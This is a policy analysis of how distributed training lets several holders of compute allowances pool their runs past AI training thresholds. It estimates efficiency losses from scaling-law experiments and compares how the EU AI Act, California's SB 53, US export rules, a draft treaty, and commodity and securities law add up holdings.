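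Training across eight sites always did worse than data-parallel training, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In Charles and colleagues' fit for data-parallel training, the loss is proportional to *P*^−0.0953. Compute grows with the square of *P*, so the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.048. Cutting the loss by 1% therefore takes nearly a quarter more compute. The last column of the table uses this relation to convert the gap into an estimated share of compute, η.

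| Parameters | Loss gap with 4 sites | Loss gap with 8 sites | Estimated η with 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 2.0% | 3.9% | 0.45 |
| 180 million | 1.1% | 2.3% | 0.62 |
| 550 million | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.70 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.80 |

Epoch AI estimated from the same experiments that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute as training at one, an η of 0.67. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the compute by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one.

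Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their DiLoCo results, in which the loss is proportional to *P*^−0.0985 × *M*^0.0116, where *M* is the number of sites. By the same conversion, η is about *M*^−0.24, or 0.72 for four sites and 0.49 for twenty. Effective compute then grows as the number of sites to the power 0.76, so adding a site always increases it, but ten times as many sites give less than six times as much effective compute.

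This formula gives small and large models the same percentage penalty, although the measured penalty shrank with size. Charles and colleagues' separate fits for each number of sites include this shrinking but are wrong in the other direction. Extended to 900 billion parameters, these fits predict that eight sites would reach a loss 3% lower than a single site using data-parallel training. That is hard to believe, especially given the group's own runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which used settings predicted from smaller models. Two sites did slightly better than data-parallel training, but four sites had a loss about 0.3% higher at both sizes. The gap was the same at 2.4 billion parameters, so it had stopped closing, though slightly wrong settings could also explain this.

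The conversion from loss to compute is uncertain too. Pistillo and Villalobos use a formula in which error falls about three times as fast with compute, which would turn the 1.1% gap at 2.4 billion parameters into an η of 0.93. But text is never fully predictable, so training can't reduce the loss to zero. As a model approaches the minimum loss, each further 1% cut takes more compute, so the same percentage gap would mean a lower η for a frontier model than for a small one.

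### How far a large pool lies outside the evidence

Training the largest model in these experiments took about 1.2×10^22 FLOP across four sites. A run by all twenty holders would use more than 8,000 times as much compute to train a model with 90 times as many parameters across five times as many sites.

Experiments with more sites used much smaller models. In Belilovsky and colleagues' tests on a 512-million-parameter model, the conversion gives an η of about 0.5 for 16 sites and 0.3 for 32 with AdamW, and about 0.75 and 0.6 with SOAP. Nobody has published a controlled comparison that combines many sites with a large model. Covenant-72B had up to 20 contributors in each round, but its developers didn't train the same model at a single site for comparison.

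Nearly all of these studies judge models by their loss. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that little research has examined how such models perform on practical tasks after fine-tuning. Two models with the same loss can have different abilities, so a regulator can't infer dangerous abilities from η.

The single site in the comparison also loses compute, because chips fail. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found in simulations that a data-parallel cluster of 150,000 chips did useful work 88% of the time, and one of 2.4 million chips only 40%. With the same chips split into eight independent groups, the figures were 98% and 80%. As a rule of thumb, a system of *M* groups wastes about as much time as a single group with 1/*M* as many chips. Splitting up a huge cluster could therefore recover some of the compute lost to distribution. A pool like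 the one in the reference case would gain little from this, because it would have only a few tens of thousands of chips.

### The reference case with losses

| η | Holders needed to reach 10^25 FLOP of effective compute | Effective compute of all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10^26 FLOP |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5×10^25 FLOP |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2×10^25 FLOP |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10^25 FLOP |

If half the pooled compute is lost (η = 0.5), four holders can reach the danger line, and all twenty together have five times the compute needed. If 80% is lost (η = 0.2), it takes ten holders to reach the line, and all twenty have twice the compute needed. All twenty would just reach the line if 90% were lost.

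An η of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for twenty sites, since it matches the formula from the scaling-law experiments and the small-model results with AdamW. It is probably too low for four sites. If η is 0.77 for three sites, as the formula implies, three holders already have 1.2×10^25 FLOP of effective compute. An η of 0.2 looks pessimistic for competent partners, because it is close to Epoch AI's estimate for 10,000 sites.

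Losses also matter less to a pool than to a company that can choose between one site and several. A company that would lose half its compute by spreading out has good reason to build a single large site. A holder in the reference case cannot buy a bigger allowance, so its alternative to an inefficient pool is a model trained on 5×10^24 FLOP. Joining gives it a better model as long as the number of partners times η is greater than 1. Partners who fall short of the line can also continue for longer if their allowances renew. Four holders with an η of 0.2 get 4×10^24 FLOP of effective compute per period and would cross the line in the third.

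### Nominal or effective compute

A legal threshold could count nominal compute, meaning every operation the partners perform, or only the effective part. Counting effective compute better serves the threshold's purpose of catching models that are likely to be dangerous. With an η of 0.2, four holders who pooled everything would train a weaker model than any one of them could train alone, yet their nominal compute would be 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the limit. Blocking such a pool prevents no danger and may stop small states from cooperating on something useful.

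Inspectors can count operations, but they cannot observe η. Measuring it would require training the same model again at a single site, in a run of comparable size. Otherwise, inspectors would have to rely on an estimate, and the partners would have reason to argue for a low one. The estimate would also go out of date. In the small-model tests, SOAP roughly doubled η for 32 sites without any new chips, so a discount that was fair when the law passed could soon be far too generous.

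Existing thresholds count all the FLOP other developers use, even if they train on poor data or pick a bad optimiser. Nominal counting therefore seems the better legal rule for pools, although it overstates what they can do. It errs on the side of caution unless distributed training turns out to be better than training at one site. A few experiments do show small gains from distributed training. In Horoi and colleagues' tests on 512 million parameters, 16 sites using the improved method slightly beat ordinary data-parallel training, but the same method did better still at a single site. Drafters can take account of η when setting the size of allowances, as long as they don't rely on today's losses as a permanent safety margin.

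### Whether thresholds survive

Compute thresholds for training work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train and models trained below the threshold are harmless, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Distributed training threatens the first condition, and better algorithms threaten the second.

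Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks that neither condition will last. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he accepts thresholds as a temporary way to pick out the few largest companies but expects them to fail as lasting regulation. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more small firms, so legislators have to raise it. Developers also learn to get better results from the same compute. He notes that some models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important tests 18 months after its release. He adds that OpenAI's o1 models improve when they spend more time reasoning about a question, and that training compute does not include the compute used for this reasoning.

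Ball sees distributed training as a further problem. The vetoed bill would have made data centres check the identity of any customer who used enough compute to train a regulated model. Ball points out that people who want to avoid such checks can learn from the rule how much compute they can use at any one facility. He also thinks distributed training will improve, because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers facing export controls would all benefit from it.

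Ball did not know whether developers could train one model across data centres owned by different companies or on different kinds of chips, and he thought a volunteer project with millions of home computers was unlikely. Runs such as Covenant-72B have since shown that one model can be trained on hardware with different owners, though at a scale far below the frontier. His example about identity checks concerns a single customer hiding the size of its run, which is structuring rather than pooling.

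*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reaches the opposite conclusion for the near future. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that each connection between chips adds a fixed delay and that signals in optical fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light. He thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Several small data centres might manage it, but less efficiently. Transformer takes it as a sign of substantial loss that companies still prefer enormous sites despite the shortage of electricity.

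Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz gave Transformer a different reason not to worry. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips for frontier training, no matter how many buildings house the chips. Governments could track those companies' purchases, and cloud providers already record how much compute each customer uses and could share that information. Transformer adds that the sites would still be too big to hide and that connecting them would require large, visible fibre-laying projects.

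These arguments are stronger against a secret frontier run than against a pool of allowance holders. Companies' preference for large sites is weak evidence about holders who are not allowed to build one. Low-communication methods also remove much of the need for new fibre, since each site in the reference case could use a connection that many businesses can buy. The count of a dozen owners applies to frontier models, which now use about a hundred times as much compute as a danger line of 10^25 FLOP. Far more organisations could reach that line, and an allowance scheme would deliberately spread compute among many of them. Heim and Pilz's point about ownership still helps a regulator, because a scheme that issues allowances already has a list of everyone who holds one.

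Transformer's "yet" refers mainly to reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between chips and could push companies towards scattered training. Erdil cautioned that researchers understood it less well. Rahman (2026) has since found, in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, that developers could exceed training thresholds with hardware below the proposed registration limits, though this would cost more than training in one place.

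Kryś and colleagues take a position between Ball's and Transformer's. They think distributed training could upset some main assumptions of compute governance, but that other tools, such as export controls, will remain relevant. Export controls restrict how many chips a country can get, and distributing a run does not create more. A limit on the total number of chips therefore still holds when their owners pool them, and every loss in η reduces what the owners can do with them. Under limits on each site or holder, a pool can make up for its losses by adding partners.

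## What present and proposed AI rules add together

Extra partners help a pool only as long as nobody adds up their compute. No legislator seems to have had pools in mind, but several regimes do count compute, and they differ in what they add up. Some count the operations that go into one model. Others count the chips in one building, the chips that one customer buys, or the computing power of several connected sites.

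### Operations on one model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of who owns the chips or where they are. That threshold is also the danger line in the reference case, so a pool of three holders crosses it.

The provider of a model that crosses the compute threshold has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The model is not banned, and the provider may argue that it does not carry systemic risk despite the compute used to train it.

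It is less clear who owes these duties in a pool. The Act defines the provider as the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add that when a consortium builds a model, the coordinator is usually the provider, but the consortium may be, and officials have to decide case by case. This works reasonably well for a pool that appoints one laboratory to run the project, but less well when partners each leave with a full copy and sell it under their own names. Each seller could then plausibly be a provider, and would owe the duties for a model trained on 10^26 FLOP after supplying a twentieth of the compute.

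The duties also depend on what the partners do with the model. The Act does not apply to models developed solely for scientific research, or to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Twenty governments could train a very large model for their defence ministries without having any duties to the Commission. This is a large gap for a regulator worried about what the partners can do with a model rather than what they sell.

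A relay raises a different problem, because each holder modifies a model that someone else trained. Under the guidelines, a developer who modifies an existing model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original is whatever version each holder receives, the second and third holders in the reference case become providers, because the second doubles the compute and the third adds half as much again. The fourth adds 5×10^24 FLOP to a model already trained with 1.5×10^25, which is exactly a third and so not enough. Every later holder adds a smaller share. The last seventeen holders would contribute 8.5×10^25 FLOP, 85% of the total, and none of them would become the model's provider.

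Under the guidelines, modifiers who don't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it use a fallback test. If the original carries systemic risk, they compare their own compute with a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. Each holder's 5×10^24 is above that, so a late holder in the relay would become a provider if it did not know the model's history, but not if it did. The Commission wrote the one-third test for unrelated companies that adapt another company's published model. It could well treat partners who follow a common plan as a consortium, which would make the test irrelevant to them, but the guidelines include no method for establishing that such a plan exists.

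California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, also sets a threshold for the computation used on a model, but at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers above the threshold must publish safety information about their models and report serious incidents. All twenty holders together reach exactly 10^26 FLOP, which is not above the threshold, but they would almost certainly do some fine-tuning and exceed it.

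The duties would then apply only to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained such a model, or started to, and has used or intends to use at least that much computing power for it. A joint venture that runs all the chips is a frontier developer. Twenty separate partners may not be, since each has used only 5×10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the amount. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, defined a person to include a group of persons acting in concert, meaning under a common agreement or understanding. A court that read SB 53 in the same way would treat the whole pool as one developer.

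SB 53 does add companies together, but only to measure revenue. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. A large corporation therefore can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. Twenty independent partners, however, are not affiliates of one another. If each owns 5% of a joint venture, the venture probably has no controlling owner either, and its own revenue might be close to zero. Twenty very rich companies could therefore build a model above the compute threshold and owe only the lighter duties.

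### Chips in one building

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set separate reporting thresholds for models and computing clusters. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to tell the government its location and computing power.

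The order defined such a cluster as machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A company with 2×10^20 operations per second divided equally among three cities would have had nothing to report under the cluster clause, however closely the sites worked together. Google DeepMind published DiLoCo about two weeks after the order, so the single-site condition fitted the engineering of its time. The order also had a separate reporting threshold for models, so a company that trained one very large model across the three cities would still have had to report the model.

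In the reference case, each holder's cluster sustains 10^18 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the cluster threshold, and all twenty together reach only a fifth of it. Adding up the sites would not have brought them into the reporting scheme. The model, trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP, would again have been at the model threshold but not over it.

The network condition would have excluded even a much larger pool. With the low-communication methods described earlier, each holder in the reference case needs a connection of about 1.7 Gbit/s, far below the condition's 100 Gbit/s. A fast link is good evidence that machines work as one cluster, but by 2026 machines without one could no longer be assumed to work separately.

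### Chips delivered to one buyer

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 counted chip shipments because it was an export control and the US government could require a licence before chips left the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

The rule would have added chips together at three levels, from the country down to the individual customer. Most middle-tier countries would each have been capped at roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. For individual customers, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), one licence exception allowed up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year to any single ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives them. The limit applied to the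 yearly total, however many shipments it took, so a buyer could not get round it by splitting an order among several suppliers.

TPP is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,832 TPP, so the yearly amount equalled about 1,700 H100s. In the reference case, a holder's cluster has a TPP of about 16 million if it runs at peak speed, and somewhat more if it does not. Each of the twenty holders could have bought its whole cluster in one year without a licence. These small orders did not count towards a country's cap either, so all twenty holders could have been in the same country. Together they would have had at least 320 million TPP, about twelve times the yearly amount for one customer.

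A buyer could reach 10^25 FLOP without pooling. At peak speed, 1,700 H100s perform that much computation in a little over two months, and the exception allowed another 1,700 the following year. A cap on deliveries limits how fast a buyer's computing power grows, but the buyer can use the chips for years afterwards.

At the third level, the rule counted one company's chips worldwide. Large data-centre builders from the United States and its closest allies could apply for a single authorisation covering many countries. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country. Officials can check these percentages only by adding up all the chips the company has installed worldwide.

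The rule also used corporate ownership to decide who was eligible for another exception, which covered companies that use chips to develop or produce hardware. According to Mondaq, this exception was closed to any company with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese firm could not qualify by opening a subsidiary in Norway. The yearly amount per consignee needed the same protection, since a group with ten subsidiaries could otherwise have claimed it ten times.

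Ownership checks would probably have caught a firm that created nineteen subsidiaries to collect extra chips. But twenty independent partners have no common parent, so officials who traced their ownership correctly would have had no reason to add their chips together.

One part of the Diffusion Rule controlled exports of the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers had not published the weights, if training had used more than 10^26 operations. Partners in a joint run send each other changes to the weights throughout training, so those in different countries might have needed a licence for each exchange. The full pool in the reference case would have stayed just within the limit, and the control ended with the rest of the rule in November 2026.

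### Computing power across linked sites

The rule that replaced it goes further towards adding sites together than any other regime in force. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and BIS issued it in mid-November 2026, with effect from 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop foreign companies from getting round existing restrictions by using American chips remotely, through data centres in third countries. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but many believed they could lawfully rent time on them in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

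The remote-access rule is an export control. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The restricted countries are China, Russia, Iran and 19 others under American arms embargoes, plus Macau. Companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places also count as restricted. Officials consider applications case by case. The requirement does not limit how much computing power anyone else can use.

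It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP, or 334 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or five of the cabinets in which Nvidia sells 72 B200s together (National Law Review, 2026). This threshold is less than half the yearly amount per customer under the Diffusion Rule, but the old limit covered what a supplier could deliver in a year, while the new one covers the access that a data centre provides at any time.

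The count covers either one data centre or several "linked data centers". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires networking infrastructure that lets the facilities "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". National Law Review adds that digital links count as well as physical ones. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s at each of three sites to the same Chinese company. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is nearly 24 million and the operator's suppliers need a licence.

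The drafters clearly had in mind an operator who splits one customer's capacity between buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites that operate as a single pooled resource, which fits a cloud company that moves customers' jobs freely among its buildings well.

A pool whose members rent from different companies fits the definition much less well. If twenty Chinese firms each rented 750 H100s from a different, unrelated operator and trained one model together by DiLoCo, each operator would provide just under 12 million TPP, while the pool would have about 237 million, nearly 20 times the threshold. The sites would replicate data, because each would regularly receive the same shared version of the model. But nobody would balance workloads between them, and each operator could argue that it sold its customer an ordinary internet connection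 and does not run its building as part of a larger whole. The definition joins its three functions with "and", which favours the operators, but it also includes digital links, which counts against them. BIS could reasonably answer that training one model on twenty sites is the sort of unified use it meant to cover.

### Two unrelated customers, each below the line

If two unconnected Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same data centre, each has access to about 7.9 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. Whether the supplier needs a licence depends on whether BIS adds the two amounts together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule "does not clearly resolve whether access provided to separate restricted customers must be combined".

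The wording gives some support to adding them. National Law Review quotes the threshold as access "to or for companies", in the plural, and the rule applies the test to what the data centre provides rather than to what any one customer receives. "Aggregate TPP" is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group, and the definition doesn't mention dividing the group by customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the calculation as counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at one data centre or across linked ones, which also suggests a single total. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises operators to find a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers.

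However, Legal 500 describes the threshold as applying to computing power provided to "an entity", in the singular. The main danger the rule addresses is one company getting enough compute to train a powerful model, and adding up unrelated small customers does little to reduce it. A data centre with fifty Chinese customers who each rent 20 H100s for office software would need a licence if the threshold applies to their combined compute, but not if it applies to each customer separately.

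Adding them together seems the more natural reading of the text and is the safer one for an operator to follow, but it is not settled law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the threshold and how BIS calculates the total as important subjects for public comments, which BIS accepts until 19 January 2027. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest.

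Even the stricter reading would not be an aggregation rule for pools. It would total compute by where the customers come from and whose building they use, regardless of any agreement between them. It would therefore combine the compute of two Chinese competitors who happened to rent in the same building, but not that of two Chinese partners who trained one model in unlinked buildings.

Under an older American control, suppliers have needed a licence since 2023 for advanced chips that are "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now interprets this to include a data centre in which such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute, and maintains that the rule always meant this. The test applies to each company's share separately, so a Chinese firm with 60% of a data centre is over the limit, while three Chinese firms with a third each appear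 to be under it, even if they are partners. If BIS does add up customers, the 12 million TPP threshold would probably cover all three together in a large data centre. Neither control would apply to them in a small one.

### Partners who train a model for someone else

The explanatory text published with the remote-access rule comes closer to addressing pooling than the threshold does. Holland & Knight report that the control covers a data centre that gives access to a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains AI models for a restricted company, provides models to it, or is "participating in the training" of models for it. The rule calls AI models "super intelligence" models.

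If nineteen of the holders in the reference case were companies from Brazil, Switzerland and other unrestricted countries, and the twentieth were Chinese, all nineteen would arguably be helping to train a model for a Chinese company. Each of their clusters has about 16 million TPP or more, which is over the threshold on its own. If they rented those clusters abroad, one restricted partner could therefore bring every partner's data centre under the licence requirement. Clusters of 750 H100s would each be under the threshold unless BIS treated the sites as linked.

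The rule applies regardless of who pays or who owns the chips, but it does depend on what the supplier knows. A supplier must collect information about how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator refuses to provide it, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. National Law Review notes that the ownership checks should stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". These checks would expose a Chinese parent behind a Singaporean subsidiary. But a cooperation agreement between independent companies would not show up in a list of shareholders, so an operator would also need to know what its customers were training and for whom.

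The rule can apply long after the chips have arrived. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a forbidden use as a new transfer that needs its own licence, even when the equipment stays in the same building with the same operator. If a restricted company joined a pool halfway through a run, the data centres involved could need licences from that point on. Operators that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the rule does not define "significant volume".

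If all twenty holders in the reference case were restricted companies renting abroad, each would exceed the threshold on its own, and pooling would not add to the supplier's obligations. If all twenty came from unrestricted countries and trained only for themselves, this control would not apply at any scale. It also does not apply to chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from an American data centre.

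The threshold also doesn't limit how long a company can use its chips. A company that stays at 757 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in about five months at peak speed, or in a little over a year at 40% of peak, which is closer to what developers achieve. A restricted company willing to wait that long could therefore pass the danger line in the reference case alone and without a licence. Pooling would make the run shorter or the model larger.

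The rule's legal basis is less secure than its wording suggests. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and it confirmed this in 2014. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed new powers from Congress, and that the bill has not become law. A court might decide that BIS can control chips but not remote access to them. The US would then need a new statute to keep adding linked sites together.

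### Preventing small clusters from joining

A draft American export rule of March 2026, which the government withdrew, would instead have required software that prevents small installations of chips from being clustered. Officials would not have needed to add up several small holdings, because the software was meant to keep them separate.

Software that limits how chips connect would prevent a buyer from obtaining ten small installations under easier conditions and simply joining them into a large one in the same building. Whether it would stop a pool spread across several sites depends on what it blocks. It could detect and block the constant, fast traffic of ordinary data-parallel training, but the occasional exchanges of low-communication training would resemble any small job saving its results. To block those too, the software would have to prevent users from copying model files in or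 out, which would make the chips useless for most honest purposes.

The draft would probably have held back anyone trying to assemble a frontier cluster from small purchases. It would have done little to stop twenty distant holders from synchronising over the internet, and nothing to stop a relay.

### Chips that work together, wherever they are

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the broadest rule for adding chips together. It would require states to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. Distant chips count as one cluster if their owners have networked them "to perform workloads together".

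The holders in the reference case could not exist under this treaty. Each has about a thousand H100s, more than 60 times the registration line, and each allowance is five times the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a training run. A fairer test uses holders small enough to fall outside the registration scheme, such as twenty owners with 16 H100s each. Together they could perform 10^25 FLOP in a year, ten times the limit. But if they network the machines to train one model, they have a single cluster of 320 H100s, which they must register. Two owners with nine H100s each would also cross the line if they networked their machines.

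Only this regime would automatically treat the chips of independent partners as a single holding. The clause would apply regardless of who owns the chips, whether the partners have a written contract, how fast the connection is or why they are cooperating. If two universities with ten H100s each shared a queue for students' jobs, they would have a covered cluster, even if no job ever used both universities' chips. "Perform workloads together" could also cover inference, scientific simulation and much else, and the drafters would have to decide how much of that they wanted to monitor.

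The clause also makes a holder's legal position depend on what it does from day to day. Sixteen chips in storage are outside the scheme until their owner joins a pool, and because they are unregistered, no inspector is monitoring them when that happens. The rule adds up the right things, but officials would need another way to find out that several holders had begun training one model.

A relay mostly falls outside the clause, because partners who carry a model between sites on a disk have not networked their chips. Sixteen H100s running at peak speed for a year perform about 5×10^23 FLOP, half the treaty's limit for one run. The separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would restrict the later turns, though sites with unregistered chips would have no inspector.

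A 2026 amendment to the draft covers chips' memory as well as their speed. Without it, someone could use slow chips with a lot of memory to stay below 16 H100-equivalents in speed and still hold a replica too large for 16 real H100s. Under the amendment, unregistered small holders would have to train a smaller model or split one across several sites.

The table applies each regime to a joint run by all twenty holders, each contributing its full allowance.

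| Regime | Status | What officials add together | Result for the pool of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | All training operations on one model, whoever performs them | Ten times over the line; the provider owes duties if the partners place the model on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Training and later modifications of one model; the revenue of affiliates | Exactly on the 10^26 line; above it, separate partners may still not count as a developer |
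| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Operations on one model; chips with fast links in a single data centre | Model exactly on the line; each cluster at 1% of the cluster line |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 | Chips per customer per year, per country, and per company for the largest builders | Every holder within the yearly amount for one customer |
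| Remote-access rule | In force since November 2026 | Computing power available to restricted companies at one data centre or linked ones | Licences needed for every cluster rented abroad if the holders are restricted companies; none if no partner is |
| Draft export rule of March 2026 | Withdrawn | Nothing; software would have kept small installations separate | Little effect on sites that exchange updates over the internet |
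| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Chips in one place, or networked to work together anywhere; operations in one run | Prohibited, as each holder's own run would be |

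## How other fields stop holders from combining or splitting around a limit

Few AI rules add up the compute of independent partners, but regulators of commodity trading, share dealing, banking and fishing have dealt for decades with people who split or combine holdings to get around a limit. American law uses a different test in each field, based on ownership, control, agreement or purpose.

### Commodity position limits

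A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a commodity, such as wheat or oil, at a fixed price on a later date. A trader who holds enough of these contracts can push prices up or down. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, therefore caps how many contracts one speculator may hold in certain commodities. Companies that use the contracts to offset a business risk can get an exemption.

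Section 150.4 of the CFTC's regulations governs whose positions count together. Its current text, in eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, contains four tests:

- **Ownership:** anyone who owns 10% or more of an account or company must add all of its positions to their own, not just their share of them.
- **Control:** anyone who controls the trading in an account must add all its positions, even if they own none of it.
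- **Agreement:** people who act under an "expressed or implied agreement or understanding" count as a single person.
- **Identical trading:** anyone who holds or controls several accounts with substantially identical strategies must add them up, in proportion to their share of each.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts. A trader holds 600 and owns 10% of a company that holds 500. The rule counts all 500 of the company's contracts as hers, not just 10% of them, so her total is 1,100 and she is over the limit. If she owned 9%, the rule would count only her own 600, unless she controlled the company's trading or had an understanding with it.

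The agreement test applies to ownership stakes as well as positions. Two partners who each own 6% of a company and act under an agreement count as one person with 12%, so they cannot avoid the 10% threshold by splitting the stake.

The exemptions mostly cover people who own part of a business but play no part in its trading. A firm with a large stake in another company can count its positions separately from that company's if neither knows the other's trading decisions, they use independently developed trading systems, they share no employees who control trading, and they trade from separate physical locations. A senior officer has to certify these conditions in a notice to the CFTC, which can demand evidence and withdraw the exemption. Passive investors in a fund usually don't have to count its positions, but the fund's operator does. None of these exemptions covers a person who runs the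 same strategy through several accounts.

*CFTC v. Hunt* (1979) was an early case on the agreement test. In 1977, members of the Hunt family of Texas together held soybean futures on more than 23 million bushels, when the limit was 3 million per person. They said each of them traded independently. A federal appeals court upheld the finding that they had acted together, so the family counted as one trader holding nearly eight times the limit.

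The system's main weakness is that it relies on traders to identify their own connections, and CFTC staff have reduced what traders must report. According to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025), staff will not recommend action against firms that file an exemption notice only when the CFTC or an exchange requests one. They will also overlook identical strategies unless someone is wilfully circumventing the limits. Staff have granted similar relief since 2017, and the latest version lasts until the CFTC writes a new rule. Three trade associations had asked for the extension, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025).

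Ropes & Gray presents the relief as commercially practical, and it may be, since a large bank could have hundreds of connected companies to describe. But officials originally had only to compare accounts to apply the identical-trading test, and in practice they now need evidence of what the trader intended. The CFTC also no longer has a complete list of firms that rely on an exemption, so it has to suspect a connection before it can ask about one.

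### Investors who act as a group

Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it publicly. Investors may buy more, but other shareholders must be able to see who might be trying to take control. The statute counts people as one person if they act as a partnership, syndicate or other group to acquire, hold or dispose of shares. Otherwise, ten allies with 4% each could gather 40% of a company without disclosing it.

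According to *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Group Formation Risks for Institutional Investors*, the law firm's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a person counts as an owner under the test if any contract, understanding or relationship gives them a say in voting or selling the shares, or if they have the right to acquire the shares within 60 days. A group forms when two or more persons agree to act together in acquiring, holding, voting or disposing of shares, even if they put nothing in writing and never meant to form a group.

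A group counts as the owner of everything its members hold. If three investors with 2% each agree to vote together, they have a combined 6% and must disclose it, even if none of them bought a share that day. The test also covers formal structures. In a published answer, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, treat a limited partnership and its two general partners as a group.

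The rules exempt some people who hold shares without seeking influence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a lender who takes shares as security does not count as their owner until the borrower defaults and the lender decides to use the voting or selling rights. eCFR's *Exemption of certain acquisitions* can also exempt a shareholder who buys shares that a company offers to all existing holders. Passive investors can generally file a shorter form.

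Proving an agreement is much harder than adding up shares, because professional investors read the same reports, attend the same conferences and often buy the same shares in the same week. In *Hallwood Realty Partners v. Gotham Partners* (2002), a company accused several of its investors of secretly forming a group. They had talked to each other and bought shares during the same period, but the trial judge did not find that they had agreed to act together. The appeals court upheld the decision.

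Two investment funds, TCI and 3G, built up stakes in the American railway CSX. Much of their interest consisted of swaps, contracts that pay an investor the gains on a share without giving them the share. In 2008 a judge inferred from the funds' contacts and the timing of their purchases that they had formed a group months before they disclosed one. In 2011 the appeals court sent the case back to him because he had not found precisely enough that their agreement concerned the CSX shares they actually owned.

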